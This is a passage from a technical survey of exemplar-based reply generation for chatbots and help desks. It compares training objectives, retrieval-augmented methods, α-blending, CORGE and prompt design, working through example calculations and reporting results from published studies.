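$$0.8 \ln 0.01 + 0.2 \ln 0.0001 \approx -5.53$$

$$\ln(0.8 \times 0.01 + 0.2 \times 0.0001) \approx -4.83$$

The good exemplar alone would score −4.61, so including the poor one lowers the score by 0.92 under the average of logs and by 0.22 under the log of the average. If the poor exemplar's probability dropped to one in a million, the average of logs would fall to −6.45, but the log of the average would still round to −4.83, because the poor exemplar can reduce the averaged probability by at most its share of the weight. With k at five, some exemplars will usually be of little use, and the average of logs penalizes the system for each of them.

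The two objectives also train the generator differently. Under the average of logs, 20% of the training signal goes to producing the reference reply from the poor exemplar, which the generator can do only by relying on the context. Under the log of the average, that share is about 0.25%, because each exemplar counts in proportion to its weight times the probability of the reply given that exemplar.

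The one-to-many problem is another reason to prefer the log of the average. Suppose two exemplars match the context equally well, and people's actual replies resemble each of them half the time. Each reply has a probability of 0.01 given the exemplar it resembles and 0.0001 given the other. Over many replies, the average of logs has a mean of −6.91 however the system divides the weight. The log of the average also has a mean of −6.91 if all the weight goes to one exemplar, but this improves to −5.29 with equal weights. The log of the average therefore rewards the system for giving weight to both exemplars.

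*Understanding and Improving the Exemplar-based Generation for Open-domain Conversation* uses the log of the average to train a chatbot, and *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020) uses the same kind of weighted sum over retrieved documents. The latter work sets out two versions. RAG-Sequence assumes that one retrieved text $z_i$ lies behind the whole reply, and RAG-Token allows a different one for each word $w_j$:

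$$p_{\text{Sequence}}(r \mid c) \approx \sum_{i} s_i \prod_{j} p(w_j \mid c, z_i, w_{<j})$$

$$p_{\text{Token}}(r \mid c) \approx \prod_{j} \sum_{i} s_i\, p(w_j \mid c, z_i, w_{<j})$$

RAG-Token can combine exemplars within a reply, which RAG-Sequence can't. Suppose two exemplars have equal weight, one mentioning gdm and the other lightdm, and that with each exemplar the generator gives the name mentioned a probability of 0.5 and the other name 0.01. A reply that names both then has a probability of only 0.005 under RAG-Sequence, because each exemplar on its own makes one of the names unlikely. Under RAG-Token the probability is 0.065, thirteen times as high. The computation for both methods grows with k, since the generator has to compute a separate prediction from each exemplar for every word.

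### Averaging the exemplars

A cheaper way to let several exemplars shape one reply is to average their vectors before the generator starts:

$$\chi = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \psi_i$$

Here $\psi_i$ is the vector for exemplar $i$. LEMPEx works this way, and Majumder and colleagues attach the mean $\chi$ to every word of the context. The generator's input stays the same size for any k, and the order of the exemplars doesn't matter.

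Averaging gives every exemplar a weight of 1/k, however well it matches, so an excellent exemplar has all the weight at k = 1 but only a tenth of it at k = 10. Near-duplicates also add up. If four of five exemplars are versions of "what happened?" and the fifth is a reassurance, the question gets four-fifths of the weight. Averaging probably suits qualities that the exemplars share, such as a sympathetic tone, but it is a poor fit for a help desk, where the useful part is often a command that appears in only one old reply.

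### Copying words through a gate

Condensing a reply into a vector can lose exact words, so in *Exemplar Guided Neural Dialogue Generation*, Cai, Chen and colleagues (2020) let the generator copy directly from the exemplar. Their system, END, retrieves ten candidates with BM25, picks the one closest in topic, and uses only that reply. The topic check is meant to filter out misleading matches. For example, "Do you have any hobbies like soccer?" shares several words with the query "Do you like art?", but its reply, "Cooking is my passion", doesn't help answer a question about art.

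For each new word, END adds up two sources of probability:

$$p(y_j = w) = \frac{1}{Z}\left(e^{\Psi_V(w)} + \sum_{m:\, r_m = w} e^{\Psi_{\text{copy}}(r_m)}\right)$$

$\Psi_V(w)$ is the ordinary score for writing the word $w$, and $\Psi_{\text{copy}}(r_m)$ is the score for copying the word at position $m$ of the exemplar. The sum covers every position where $w$ occurs, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The full system has a third term for words that fit the conversation's topic.

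Suppose "know" has an ordinary score of 2.5 and "download" has 1.0. Their exponentials are 12.2 and 2.7, which favors the reply "I don't know". If the exemplar contains "download" with a copy score of 3.0, the exponential of that score adds 20.1, which raises "download" to 22.8 and puts it ahead of "know". Copying can also add a program name that is missing from END's 20,000-word vocabulary to the reply.

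A gate controls how strongly the exemplar affects the scores. At each word the system computes a number $g$ between 0 and 1 from the exemplar, the topic and the reply so far, and blends two scores:

$$\Psi(w) = (1 - g)\,\Psi_{\text{plain}}(w) + g\,\Psi_{\text{guided}}(w)$$

The guided score depends more on the exemplar and topic, so the gate can open for a technical term and close for the words around it.

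The formula would extend to several exemplars by summing over the words in all of them. A word that occurs in three exemplars would then get three boosts, which would help if the exemplars contained the same fix but hurt if they shared an irrelevant phrase. Cai and colleagues did not test this.

Three students compared END's replies with those of six other systems on 500 test contexts. END won between 52.5% and 57.4% of the comparisons and lost between 19.6% and 23.7%, and the rest were ties. Against the Exemplar Encoder-Decoder it won 55.7% and lost 20.9%. None of the six was END without its exemplar, so the ratings don't show how much of the preference was due to the exemplar. Cai and colleagues did remove parts of the system one at a time, but they scored those versions only by automatic measures:

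| Version of END | BLEU | Distinct words (%) | Distinct three-word sequences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 1.281 | 2.06 | 10.33 |
| Without the exemplar | 1.302 | 1.35 | 6.23 |
| Without topic words | 1.160 | 1.66 | 8.43 |
| Without the gate | 1.228 | 1.81 | 8.66 |

Cai and colleagues write that performance drops on every measure without either the exemplar or the topic words, but in their results BLEU was slightly higher without the exemplar. The gap of 0.021 is too small to mean much, and removing the exemplar did lower another measure, which compares the average word vectors of the generated and reference replies, from 74.97 to 73.42. The exemplar's clearest effect was that replies used a wider range of words, though the measure of variety doesn't assess whether those words were the right ones.

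One printed reply suggests that END sometimes copied words from an exemplar without preserving its advice. A user asked why two downloads of Ubuntu had failed, and the exemplar advised trying a different mirror and burning a new disc. END replied "I'm trying to download some stuff from the repo." The copied words fit the subject, but the reply reads as if it came from another person downloading something rather than from a helper.

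Cai and colleagues also found that the Exemplar Encoder-Decoder wrote less varied replies than a plain generator, with 1.05% distinct three-word sequences compared with 1.98%. Pandey and colleagues had found the opposite, counting 29,447 distinct sequences for the Exemplar Encoder-Decoder and 22,417 for HRED. Cai and colleagues used 57,402 training pairs from film discussions and Ubuntu chats, about a ninth as many as Pandey and colleagues used for Ubuntu alone. A smaller and more mixed store would give worse matches, which may explain the difference.

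### Mixing in predictions word by word

A system can also search its store again before generating each word. Bonetta, Cancelliere and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval-Augmented Transformer-XL for Close-Domain Dialog Generation*, trained an ordinary language model on conversations between customers and assistants. They then ran it over the same conversations and saved each word an assistant had used, paired with the model's internal vector just before that word. Leaving out the customers' words almost halved the store.

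To choose the next word of a new reply, the system finds the saved vectors nearest to its current one. If $d_n$ is the distance to neighbour $n$ and $w_n$ is the word saved with it, then

$$p_{\text{near}}(w) = \frac{\sum_{n:\, w_n = w} e^{-d_n}}{\sum_n e^{-d_n}}$$

$$p(w) = \lambda\, p_{\text{near}}(w) + (1 - \lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(w)$$

where $p_{\text{LM}}$ is the language model's own prediction. Suppose a reply has reached "e.g." and the model gives "the" a probability of 0.30 and "gdm" only 0.02. The three nearest entries are "gdm" at distance 1.0, "gdm" at 1.5 and "the" at 2.0, which makes $p_{\text{near}}$ 0.81 for "gdm" and 0.19 for "the". With $\lambda$ at 0.4, "gdm" ends up at 0.34 and "the" at 0.25, so the system writes the name.

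In this method, k is the number of neighbours retrieved for each word, and each neighbour may come from a different conversation. A k of 50 is therefore not comparable to 50 exemplars in a prompt. Raising k is fairly safe, because a neighbour's weight falls exponentially with distance and the neighbours' combined share never exceeds $\lambda$. Bonetta and colleagues do not report how many neighbours they used.

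On Taskmaster-1, a set of 7,708 conversations about tasks such as ordering pizza, the search raised BLEU from 7.09 to 8.30. On 1.3 million chats from a financial call centre, it raised BLEU from 39.96 to 41.72. The best values of $\lambda$ were 0.4 and 0.5, which gave the neighbours nearly as much weight as the model. No people rated the replies, and BLEU measures overlap with a reference reply, which favours a method that repeats what agents usually write. BLEU was much higher on the call centre chats, probably because the agents often used standard sentences.

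Storage is the main obstacle. Three months of the call centre's chats, a quarter of the training data, produced 176 million entries, which took up about 500 gigabytes. Quality may also suffer: *KNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (2023) found that mixing in neighbours makes human text more predictable to a model but can make the model's own free writing worse. Call-centre replies are much more constrained than free writing, so this is more of a concern for casual chat than for support.

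More recent work has tried to keep the benefit without the search. *Memory Decoder* (2025) trains a small additional network to imitate the predictions the neighbours would have given. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) also replaces the search with a small trained network. Neither design requires choosing k when writing a reply, but a developer can no longer correct the system by deleting an outdated conversation from the store.

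### Putting exemplars in a prompt

Today's language models usually combine exemplars that have been pasted into the prompt as text. *Automated First-Reply Generation for IT Support Tickets* (Jeršek, Kenda and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes the first reply to a support ticket this way. It retrieves four times as many candidates as it needs from a store of 1,386 past tickets, then reranks them. Overall similarity makes up half of the reranking score, and being the same type of ticket makes up a fifth. The rest depends on how similar the titles and descriptions are and on the quality of the old reply.

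The four or five best tickets go into a prompt for GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. The prompt also contains the new ticket, the type of reply it needs (a form to fill in, a personal reply or a status update), and the organisation's rules on tone. The table shows an example prompt with the same parts, using three exemplars and invented wording.

| Part of the prompt | Text |
|---|---|
| Task and tone | Write the first reply to the new ticket below. Be brief and polite. Use the past replies as a guide to content and style. Do not copy names, dates or ticket numbers from them, and do not claim to have changed anything. |
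| Past ticket 1 | Problem: The VPN drops every few minutes at home. Reply: Please tell us which version of the VPN program you have and whether a network cable helps. |
| Past ticket 2 | Problem: The VPN rejects my new password. Reply: Please connect to the office network, lock and unlock your laptop, and try again. |
| Past ticket 3 | Problem: I have a new phone and the VPN no longer sends me a code. Reply: Please remove the old phone on the self-service page and register the new one. |
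| New ticket | Title: Can't log in to VPN. Description: I replaced my phone yesterday and now it asks for a code I don't have. Reply type: personal. |

The model reads all the exemplars together, so it can combine the fix from ticket 3 with the practice of asking for details from ticket 1. The exemplars have no assigned weights, and the model doesn't see their retrieval scores, so a weak fifth match appears the same as a strong first one unless the prompt marks the difference. Raising k gives the model more material, but it also has to select the parts that apply.

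Jeršek and colleagues compared the system's replies to 80 held-out tickets with the replies that staff had sent. The system's replies averaged 0.78 and 0.80 on two measures of similarity in meaning, where 1 is the maximum. The lower score came from the model that was also used for retrieval. Some replies contained leftover placeholder text. The researchers did not ask people to rate the replies or test the prompt without past tickets or with a different number of them. GPT-4 might have scored nearly as well with the tone rules alone.

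In the help-desk study at Purdue, Barezi and colleagues told the model to use only information from the five retrieved resolutions and to keep commands exactly as written. These instructions did not specify which resolutions to leave out, and the model still included fixes from similar but different tickets. The inapplicable steps in its long answers came from those fixes.

Writing separate answers and then merging them did not work well either. Purdue's full assistant gets one answer from the fine-tuned ticket model and one from a search of the manuals, and a language model combines the two. The merged answers scored 2.66 for correctness, below both the manual answers (2.78) and the ticket answers (3.20). For 30% of questions, the merged answer scored at least half a point below the weaker of the two original answers. Part of the problem was a rule to favor the manuals on concrete facts,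 which pulled answers towards the source that was less often right.

Choosing one answer and leaving it unchanged did better. When a language model made the choice, correctness rose to 3.08, still below the ticket model alone. Perfect choices would have given 3.41. Given each pair of answers in both orders, the language model picked the same answer both times for only 51% of the questions.

### Order, labels and length

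The order of exemplars in a prompt also affects what the model writes. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave 15 language models ten sets of examples, each in ten orders. The tasks were sorting texts into categories, answering exam questions and solving maths problems. Accuracy typically varied by 2.0 percentage points when only the order changed and by 2.3 when the examples changed. When the model had to write out an answer, the choice of examples mattered more than their order. An order that worked well on one set of maths problems was no better than a random order on another.

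The position of the whole block of examples in the prompt also matters. Cobbina and Zhou (2025), in *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, moved the same five examples around in the prompts of ten models. The models usually did best with the examples before the question and worst with them after it. In news summarisation, the task closest to writing a reply, examples at the start of the prompt improved 49% of a small model's summaries, compared with 1% for examples at the end. There were exceptions, such as a much larger model that did better at arithmetic with the examples last.

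Within the block, the last example may influence the model most. In *SMMILE* (2025), a test on medical images, accuracy was up to 71 percentage points higher when the last example had the same answer as the question, and up to 47 points lower when the first example did. None of these three studies tested dialogue, where replies don't come from a short list of answers. A reasonable starting point is to put the exemplars before the new ticket with the closest one last, as in the prompt above, and to check replies for copying, because the last exemplar's influence could also make the model repeat it.

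Labels can restore some of the information that a prompt loses. Keeping each old problem next to its reply shows why the reply was right, and a clear boundary makes the model less likely to mistake a past customer's details for the current customer's. Barezi and colleagues label each excerpt from the manuals with its relevance and tell the model not to build an answer from weakly relevant ones. Past tickets could be labeled the same way, though the researchers did not test the labels separately.

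The instructions may matter more than the exemplars. In *Crafting a Good Prompt or Providing Exemplary Dialogues?* (Pu, Wan and colleagues, 2024), language models chatted in Chinese while playing a described character. Changing the instructions was the most direct and economical way to improve their replies. Among the exemplars, random ones did best and those whose context was identical to the new one did worst, possibly because the random ones were more varied. This challenges the practice of searching for the closest match, at least in casual chat. A help desk is different because the user needs a particular fix, and a random ticket is unlikely to contain it.

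Each exemplar also adds tokens to the prompt, which the developer pays for with every message. The replies that Jeršek and colleagues stored average 387 characters, or about 100 tokens at four characters per token, so five of them fit easily. Complete support cases can be much longer. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RAFT*, a Microsoft system, note that real cases often run to tens of thousands of tokens, and even the synthetic cases in their main test average 2,767. They allowed at most five cases and 6,000 tokens per search, so only two cases of average length would fit in full.

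Before storing a past case, RAFT has a language model condense it into a short timeline that includes the cause and fix if the case records them. The search compares the current problem with individual stages of old cases but returns the whole timeline, so the model also gets the outcome. Given only a customer's first message, RAFT found a past case with the same cause and fix 84.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for ordinary retrieval under the same limits. Zhang and colleagues tested only the search and did not have a model write replies from the results.

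When length is limited, k can vary from message to message. RAFT works down its ranked list, adding exemplars until it has enough or the next one would not fit. A message might get five short exemplars or a single long one, and a very long exemplar near the top can keep out shorter ones below it.

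## Training the generator to use exemplars without parroting them

An exemplar doesn't help if the generator ignores it, and it can make the reply worse if the generator just repeats it. *Understanding and Improving the Exemplar-based Generation for Open-domain Conversation* gives an example in which a speaker says time flies because their job keeps them constantly busy. The retriever found the old reply "It's hard to get anything done with coworkers around." One generator ignored this and asked about hobbies like gardening. Another scrambled it into "anything done with coworkers gets to get done with anything". A third adapted the idea to the speaker's situation: "It's hard to get things done with coworkers when you're busy all the time."

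The three generators had the same design and received the same exemplar, but they had been trained with different exemplars. An exemplar can be a sensible reply without helping to predict the reference reply, as with the definition of a dm. A generator trained with many such exemplars learns to write from the context alone.

If the exemplar is instead the reference reply with one word changed, copying it gets an almost perfect score, so training doesn't teach the generator to check whether the exemplar suits the context. Neither behavior works in live use, where the exemplar is usually a reasonable reply to a slightly different conversation.

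### More copying and better ratings in Retrieve and Refine

Weston and colleagues encountered the first problem in 2018. Their system, Retrieve and Refine, appends a separator and one retrieved reply to the conversation (k = 1, in training and in use), and a recurrent network writes the new reply from the whole text. They had already tried to make the training exemplars helpful by taking the retriever's top 100 replies for each training turn and keeping the one closest in meaning to the reference reply.

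Weston and colleagues found that retrieved exemplars helped their generator no more than random ones. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. A perplexity of 30 means the model is about as unsure of each word as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely ones. The generator scored 31.4 without exemplars, 31.8 with retrieved ones and 32.0 with random ones. Perplexity fell to 9.2 when the exemplar was the reference reply itself, so the generator could use an exemplar that gave the answer away.

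Weston and colleagues then made two variants. In the first, marked with a plus sign, they removed the speaker's invented biography from the generator's input but not the retriever's, so the generator had to rely more on the exemplar. The second, marked with two plus signs, adds a rule that if a reply shares more than 60% of its words with the exemplar, the system sends the exemplar word for word instead.

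The rule fixed a fault in how the generator edited exemplars. When it copied most of an exemplar and changed a word or two, the change was a mistake more often than not. For example, one exemplar read "i once broke my nose trying to peak in on a jazz concert", and the generator replaced "peak" with "glacier".

The table shows how often each system's replies shared over 80% of their words with the retrieved reply, and the ratings people gave after chatting with the system.

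| System | Replies with over 80% exemplar overlap | Engagingness (out of 5) | Consistency (out of 5) | People who picked the right biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator without exemplars | 3% | 2.70 | 3.90 | 90% |
| Retrieve and Refine | 8% | 2.94 | 3.72 | 90% |
| Retrieve and Refine+ | 42% | 3.50 | 3.55 | 71% |
| Retrieve and Refine++ | 53% | 3.80 | 3.80 | 65% |
| Retrieval alone | 100% | 3.66 | 3.61 | 73% |

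With about 100 conversations per system, the differences between 2.70 and 2.94 and between 3.66 and 3.80 could be chance, but the rise from 2.94 to 3.80 is far too large to be. People clearly preferred the variants that copied more, but they also found it harder to tell who was supposed to be speaking. Picking the right biography 65% of the time is a poor result, since random guessing would get 50%.

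Both things can happen in the same conversation. In one, the ++ system said that it never ate vegetables and later that it owned a Nissan Sentra. Both details came from retrieved replies, and neither was in its biography. Weston and colleagues credit these details with making the conversation more engaging. Copying isn't the only possible cause of the lost identity, because both variants also removed the biography from the generator's input. The study didn't test a version that copies heavily and keeps the biography.

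The advantage was much smaller when people compared single replies side by side. Excluding ties, the ++ system won 53.7% of comparisons with the plain generator and 54.5% of those with retrieval alone. Against the plain generator, it did about as well when it copied a reply (53.8%) as when it wrote its own (53.6%).

### Showing the generator the answer some of the time

A more direct way to keep the generator from ignoring the exemplar is to make the exemplar more useful during training. *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* introduced α-blending, which replaces the exemplar with the reference reply in a share α of the training examples. The generator can predict those replies perfectly by copying, so it learns to use the exemplar. Raising α should gradually make it copy more and write less of its own. The *Recipes* team, also at Facebook, needed α-blending only when the retrieved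 text came from conversations. When it was a fact from Wikipedia, the training data already linked each fact to the reply that used it.

The team tested α = 0.5 with a small transformer generator with 90 million weights, again using one exemplar per reply. In the first test, each system chatted with itself and people chose the speaker they would rather talk to. The version with exemplars beat the plain generator 60% to 40% and lost to retrieval alone by the same margin.

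The plain generator had a simpler fault: its replies were very short. When the team made both systems write at least 20 tokens and had people chat with them, the exemplar version won by only 56% to 44%, which could be chance. When the team removed the minimum length and ran new chats, the exemplar version won clearly again. Much of its advantage therefore came from fixing short, dull replies, and a length rule fixed them about as well. With a generator thirty times larger, the exemplars may even have made replies worse. People preferred the plain version to Google's chatbot Meena 75% of the time, and the exemplar version to Meena 70% of the time.

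These results are from 2020. Today's language models seldom write too little, so adding exemplars now probably brings less of this benefit.

Nekvinda and Dušek (2022), in *AARGH! End-to-end Retrieval-Generation for Task-Oriented Dialog*, measured how much copying different values of α produce. Their system, AARGH, replies to people who want to book hotels, trains and restaurants, using the MultiWOZ conversations. Its retriever looks for past contexts in which the human agent took the same next action, such as asking for a departure time, and the generator gets the single best reply (k = 1). The replies contain placeholders for names and reference numbers, so a copied reply does not normally include another customer's details.

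| Measure | Generator without exemplars | AARGH, α = 0.05 | AARGH, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies identical to the exemplar | – | 14.2% | 85.0% |
| Distinct three-word sequences | 3,209 | 8,200 | 19,813 |
| Conversations with a suitable offer | 77.0% | 81.2% | 89.6% |
| Conversations that met the user's requests | 66.4% | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| Reference overlap (BLEU) | 18.6 | 17.3 | 12.1 |
| Average human rank (1 is best, 4 is worst) | 2.03 | 1.91 | 2.30 |
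| Replies ranked last | 10.4% | 6.1% | 24.6% |

The version that copied most scored best on variety and on both measures of task success. But five linguists who ranked the replies for 346 turns put it last about a quarter of the time, and its average rank was significantly worse than the others'. In one case, a user asked for a taxi to the Yippee Noodle Bar, and the system replied that it just needed to know the destination. The retriever probably found that reply because taxi-booking agents normally ask for the destination, but this user had already given it.

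The cautious version had the best average rank, but its lead over the plain generator could have been due to chance. A low α made the language more varied without measurably lowering people's opinion of the replies, but the study doesn't establish that people preferred them.

The right α also depends on the retriever, so a developer who changes the retriever would have to tune α again. Nekvinda and Dušek tried five retrievers with α = 0.4, and the share of exact copies ranged from 45% to 89%.

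In *Building a Role Specified Open-Domain Dialogue System Leveraging Large-Scale Language Models*, Bae, Kwak and colleagues (2022) describe a Korean chatbot they built to phone older people who live alone. They report finding no useful value of α, because the generator copied every retrieved reply at some values and ignored every one at others.

A simplified calculation shows how α-blending can produce such a jump. During training, the generator can't be sure whether an exemplar is the reference reply or just a retrieved one, but each word that matches makes the first possibility more likely. Suppose that a reply other than the exemplar matches the exemplar's next word 10% of the time. After $n$ matching words, the probability that the exemplar is the reference reply is

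$$P_n = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + (1 - \alpha)\,0.1^n}$$

With α at 0.05, this probability starts at 0.05 and rises to 0.34 after one word, 0.84 after two and 0.98 after three. With α at 0.4, it is already 0.87 after one word. At either setting, once the first two words of a reply match the exemplar, the best prediction is that the reply will keep following it.

The first word therefore largely determines whether the generator copies the exemplar. Suppose that without an exemplar, the generator would give its most probable first word a probability of 0.3 and the exemplar's first word 0.1. With α at 0.05, these become about 0.29 and 0.15, so the generator starts its own sentence. With α at 0.4, they become 0.18 and 0.46. A system that always writes the most probable word, as AARGH did in these tests, will then start with the exemplar's word and copy the rest. A real generator can also take into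 account how well the exemplar suits the context, which should make the change less abrupt. But α-blending doesn't teach the generator to take an idea from an exemplar and put it in new words, because only by luck does it see an exemplar that is close to the reference reply without being identical to it.

Bae and colleagues had the system choose between a retrieved reply and a generated one instead of blending them. Their retriever picks a reply from a vetted collection, and a language model measures how predictable that reply is in the current conversation. If it is predictable enough, the system sends it unchanged. Otherwise, a generator writes a new reply without using the retrieved one as input. The system sent a stored reply 68% of the time. Crowd workers who chatted with it had to correct 2.6% of its replies, compared with 3.8% for the generator alone and 7.0% for the retriever with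 the same check. This approach works well when a stored reply fits as it is, but it can't adapt an old reply to a new conversation, which is the main attraction of exemplars.

### CORGE: similar meaning, different words

CORGE, the training method from the 2021 study that opened this section, tries to supply the missing kind of exemplar, one that means roughly the same as the reference reply but uses different words. The generator can then benefit from the exemplar's meaning but gains little by copying it. The method has three steps and uses five exemplars for each training context (k = 5).

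First, the retriever searches with the reference reply instead of the context, and scores each stored reply by the dot product of its vector and the reference reply's vector. In one example from the paper, the context asks what kind of animals someone looks after, and the reference reply mentions working with lions and monkeys. An ordinary search with the context returned "I raise two dogs." The search with the reference reply returned sentences such as "I work with lots of different animals", which help to predict the reference reply.

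This search also returns near-copies of the reference reply, so the second step removes them. CORGE compares the words in the two replies by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of distinct words they share divided by the number of distinct words in either:

$$J(z, r) = \frac{|W_z \cap W_r|}{|W_z \cup W_r|}$$

where $W_z$ and $W_r$ are the sets of words in the exemplar and the reference reply. If the similarity is above 0.6, CORGE swaps the exemplar for a random reply from the store. In the animal example the reference reply begins "I work with a variety of animals", and the search returned exactly that sentence as an exemplar. The two share 7 of 11 distinct words, which gives 0.64, so CORGE removes it. (The paper prints a similarity of 0.9 for this pair, which is also over the limit.)

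The CORGE paper mistakenly describes removing exemplars whose Jaccard *distance* from the reference reply is larger than 0.6. Distance is one minus similarity, so that rule would remove exemplars with different words and keep near-copies. A reimplementation should use Jaccard similarity instead, which fits both the purpose of the step and the paper's printed examples.

The remaining exemplars fit the reference reply, but some don't fit the context, and the random replacements probably fit neither. In the third step, the retriever scores each exemplar against the context, and a softmax turns the scores into weights. Training then maximises the log of the weighted average probability, which is the second of the two objectives Pandey and colleagues gave. "He works with various people" got a weight of 0.0 for the question about animals, so it had almost no effect on training.

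CORGE leaves the retriever unchanged during training. When the researchers trained the retriever together with the generator, its scores for different exemplars became almost equal. In two older systems that train both parts together, the generator learned to ignore the exemplars, so the retriever got no useful feedback. One of these systems retrieved the same meaningless entry, "nicde", in every example the paper prints.

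The researchers measured exemplar overlap with BLEU-2, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts shared words and word pairs. They also measured how well each generator predicted the reference reply when given an exemplar similar to that reply and when given one identical to it. Every system in the table used the same 90-million-weight generator from *Recipes*.

| Training method | Exemplar overlap (BLEU-2) | Perplexity with a similar exemplar | Perplexity with the reference reply as exemplar |
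|---|---|---|---|
| No exemplars | – | 13.79 | 13.79 |
| Ordinary training with exemplars | 0.030 | 13.37 | 8.52 |
| α-blending, α = 0.5 | 0.319 | 16.99 | 3.06 |
| CORGE | 0.102 | 11.53 | 4.86 |
| CORGE without removing near-copies | 0.332 | 32.91 | 1.70 |
| CORGE without searching by reference reply | 0.034 | 13.82 | 8.66 |
| CORGE without relevance weights | 0.074 | 11.75 | 6.48 |

Ordinary training produced a generator that almost ignored its exemplars. α-blending produced one that predicted the reference reply very well when the exemplar was that reply itself, but did worse than a generator without exemplars when the exemplar was only similar. One would expect this pattern from a system that mostly copies. CORGE fell between the two in how much its replies overlapped with the exemplars, and was the best at predicting the reference reply from a similar exemplar. This last test somewhat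 favours CORGE, because the researchers found the similar exemplars by searching with the reference reply, as CORGE does in training.

The lower rows show the effect of removing each step. When near-copies were left in, overlap tripled and perplexity with a similar exemplar rose from 11.53 to 32.91, so filtering them out accounts for nearly all of the reduction in copying. Without the search by reference reply, the generator again ignored its exemplars. Removing the relevance weights made the least difference.

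In actual use, CORGE has no reference reply to search with, so it searches with the context and gives the generator only the top result (k = 1). The generator therefore works from less helpful exemplars than it trained on. Human ratings are the fairer test because they cover this condition. Three raters compared replies for each of 100 contexts, and the percentages below exclude ties.

| CORGE compared with | More appropriate | More informative |
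|---|---|---|
| Generator without exemplars | 57.7% | 54.6% |
| Retrieval alone | 52.6% | 51.9% |
| Ordinary training with exemplars | 54.4% | 53.4% |
| α-blending | 53.2% | 51.6% |

Only the 57.7% is statistically significant. There is fair evidence that CORGE made replies more appropriate than using no exemplars, but its lead over the other ways of training with exemplars could be chance. All these generators wrote at least 20 tokens, so CORGE's gain can't come from longer replies alone. The same minimum removed most of α-blending's advantage in 2020, and here the α-blended generator again only tied with the plain one on appropriateness, at 50.2%.

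CORGE also helped a second design, MatToGen, which passes only the meaningful words of an exemplar to the generator. On appropriateness, MatToGen won 48.1% of comparisons with the plain generator when trained with its own method and 58.0% when trained with CORGE. Retrieval increased the time per reply only slightly, from 0.48 to 0.52 seconds.

### Copying by prompted language models

Developers who put exemplars in a large language model's prompt usually skip this training. The model can already use examples, because its general training includes a lot of text in which earlier passages help to predict later ones. It can still copy too much, though most recent measurements of this come from tasks other than writing replies from retrieved conversations.

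The study closest to dialogue is *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025), which compared replies by models and people in the same conversations. In 79% of cases, the models reused significantly more of the conversation's words than people did. Models with the kind of instruction training used for chatbots also repeated more proper nouns from the previous turn. Larger models were slightly closer to people, but the difference could be due to chance. The study measured copying from the current conversation, where repeating a name is often harmless. If models also copy names from exemplars, their replies would contain names from someone else's conversation.

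Other studies have looked at copying from examples in the prompt, using puzzles with one right answer. One prompt in *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (2024) lists several words with their vowel counts and ends with "Florida", whose count the model must supply. The right answer is 3, but a model may answer 1 or 2 because those numbers appear in the examples. Smaller models made many such errors. The paper's remedy is to find the neurons that trigger the copying and switch them off, which requires access to the model's weights.

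Size no longer explains why some models copy more than others. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) tested 17 models on prompts where the correct answer is a new combination of parts that the examples show separately. The test compared the probabilities each model gave to that answer and to one it could copy from the prompt. Six models put at least 70% of the combined probability on the copied answer, eight put at most 30% on it, and three were in between. Pythia-12B, an older model with 12 billion weights, was among the six that mostly copied, while the newer Qwen3-1.7B, with about a seventh as many weights, mostly favored the correct answer. A developer therefore can't assume that a bigger model will copy less, and has to test the model they plan to use.

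Very long prompts may cause even strong models to parrot again. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) gave models maths problems inside 64,000 tokens of text and counted how often their reasoning repeated ten-word stretches of that text. Accuracy was lower where models copied more, including for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model of late 2025. Hard problems may cause both the copying and the errors, so the result doesn't prove that copying lowers accuracy, but it suggests caution about filling a long prompt with complete past conversations.

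### What instructions and fine-tuning change

Instructions can increase copying. *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (2025) tested three prompts that tell a model to answer in the words of the documents it is given. All three led to much more copying than prompts that only asked for sources. Copying is appropriate for manuals but not for old replies from strangers' conversations, so a support bot that retrieves both needs different instructions for each.

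There is less evidence that instructions can reduce copying. OpenAI's *realtime prompting guide* and xAI's *Speech to Speech API* both warn that their voice models follow sample phrases closely, and recommend adding a rule about variety if replies become repetitive. OpenAI's *Seven tips for prompting voice agents with the Realtime API* suggests labelling sample phrases "vary, don't always reuse" and instructing the model not to repeat a sentence.

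None of these guides gives figures, and the second instruction addresses a slightly different fault, since a model with three sample greetings could obey it by using each one once, word for word. An instruction to write the reply afresh would matter more for exemplars. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, written for the company's current models, gives a similar instruction for another kind of borrowed text. During long tasks, GPT-6.2 can carry shorthand from its own reasoning or from other AI agents into its answer, so OpenAI suggests prompting it to write the answer afresh for the intended reader. The same wording might work for retrieved replies, but a developer should measure exemplar overlap with and without it.

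Fine-tuning a language model with examples in its prompt brings back both of the original failures. In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) studied how to choose the examples used in training. They fine-tuned four open models of 1 to 8 billion weights on translation, database queries and turning requests into formal commands, but not on dialogue. For translation, each training prompt contained a random number of examples from zero to five, and each test prompt contained five.

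Models trained with random examples learned to ignore them. When a test prompt contained a close match, these models did worse than models trained without examples. Models trained with the most similar examples used close matches well but were usually weaker when there were none. They were also more likely to copy blindly. To test for blind copying, Malu and colleagues shuffled the examples so that each input had the wrong answer beside it, then checked whether a model followed the answer next to the most similar input or copied one of the others. They describe this as a stress test, since no real prompt looks like that.

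Their solution is to mix random and similar examples. Most training prompts have random examples, some have only similar ones, and some have several random examples and one that is likely to be similar. This last type of prompt rewards a model for finding the relevant example and ignoring the rest. In a small share of prompts, one example is a paraphrase of the current input with the correct answer. Models trained on this mixture were among the best at every level of similarity and did not show the extra copying.

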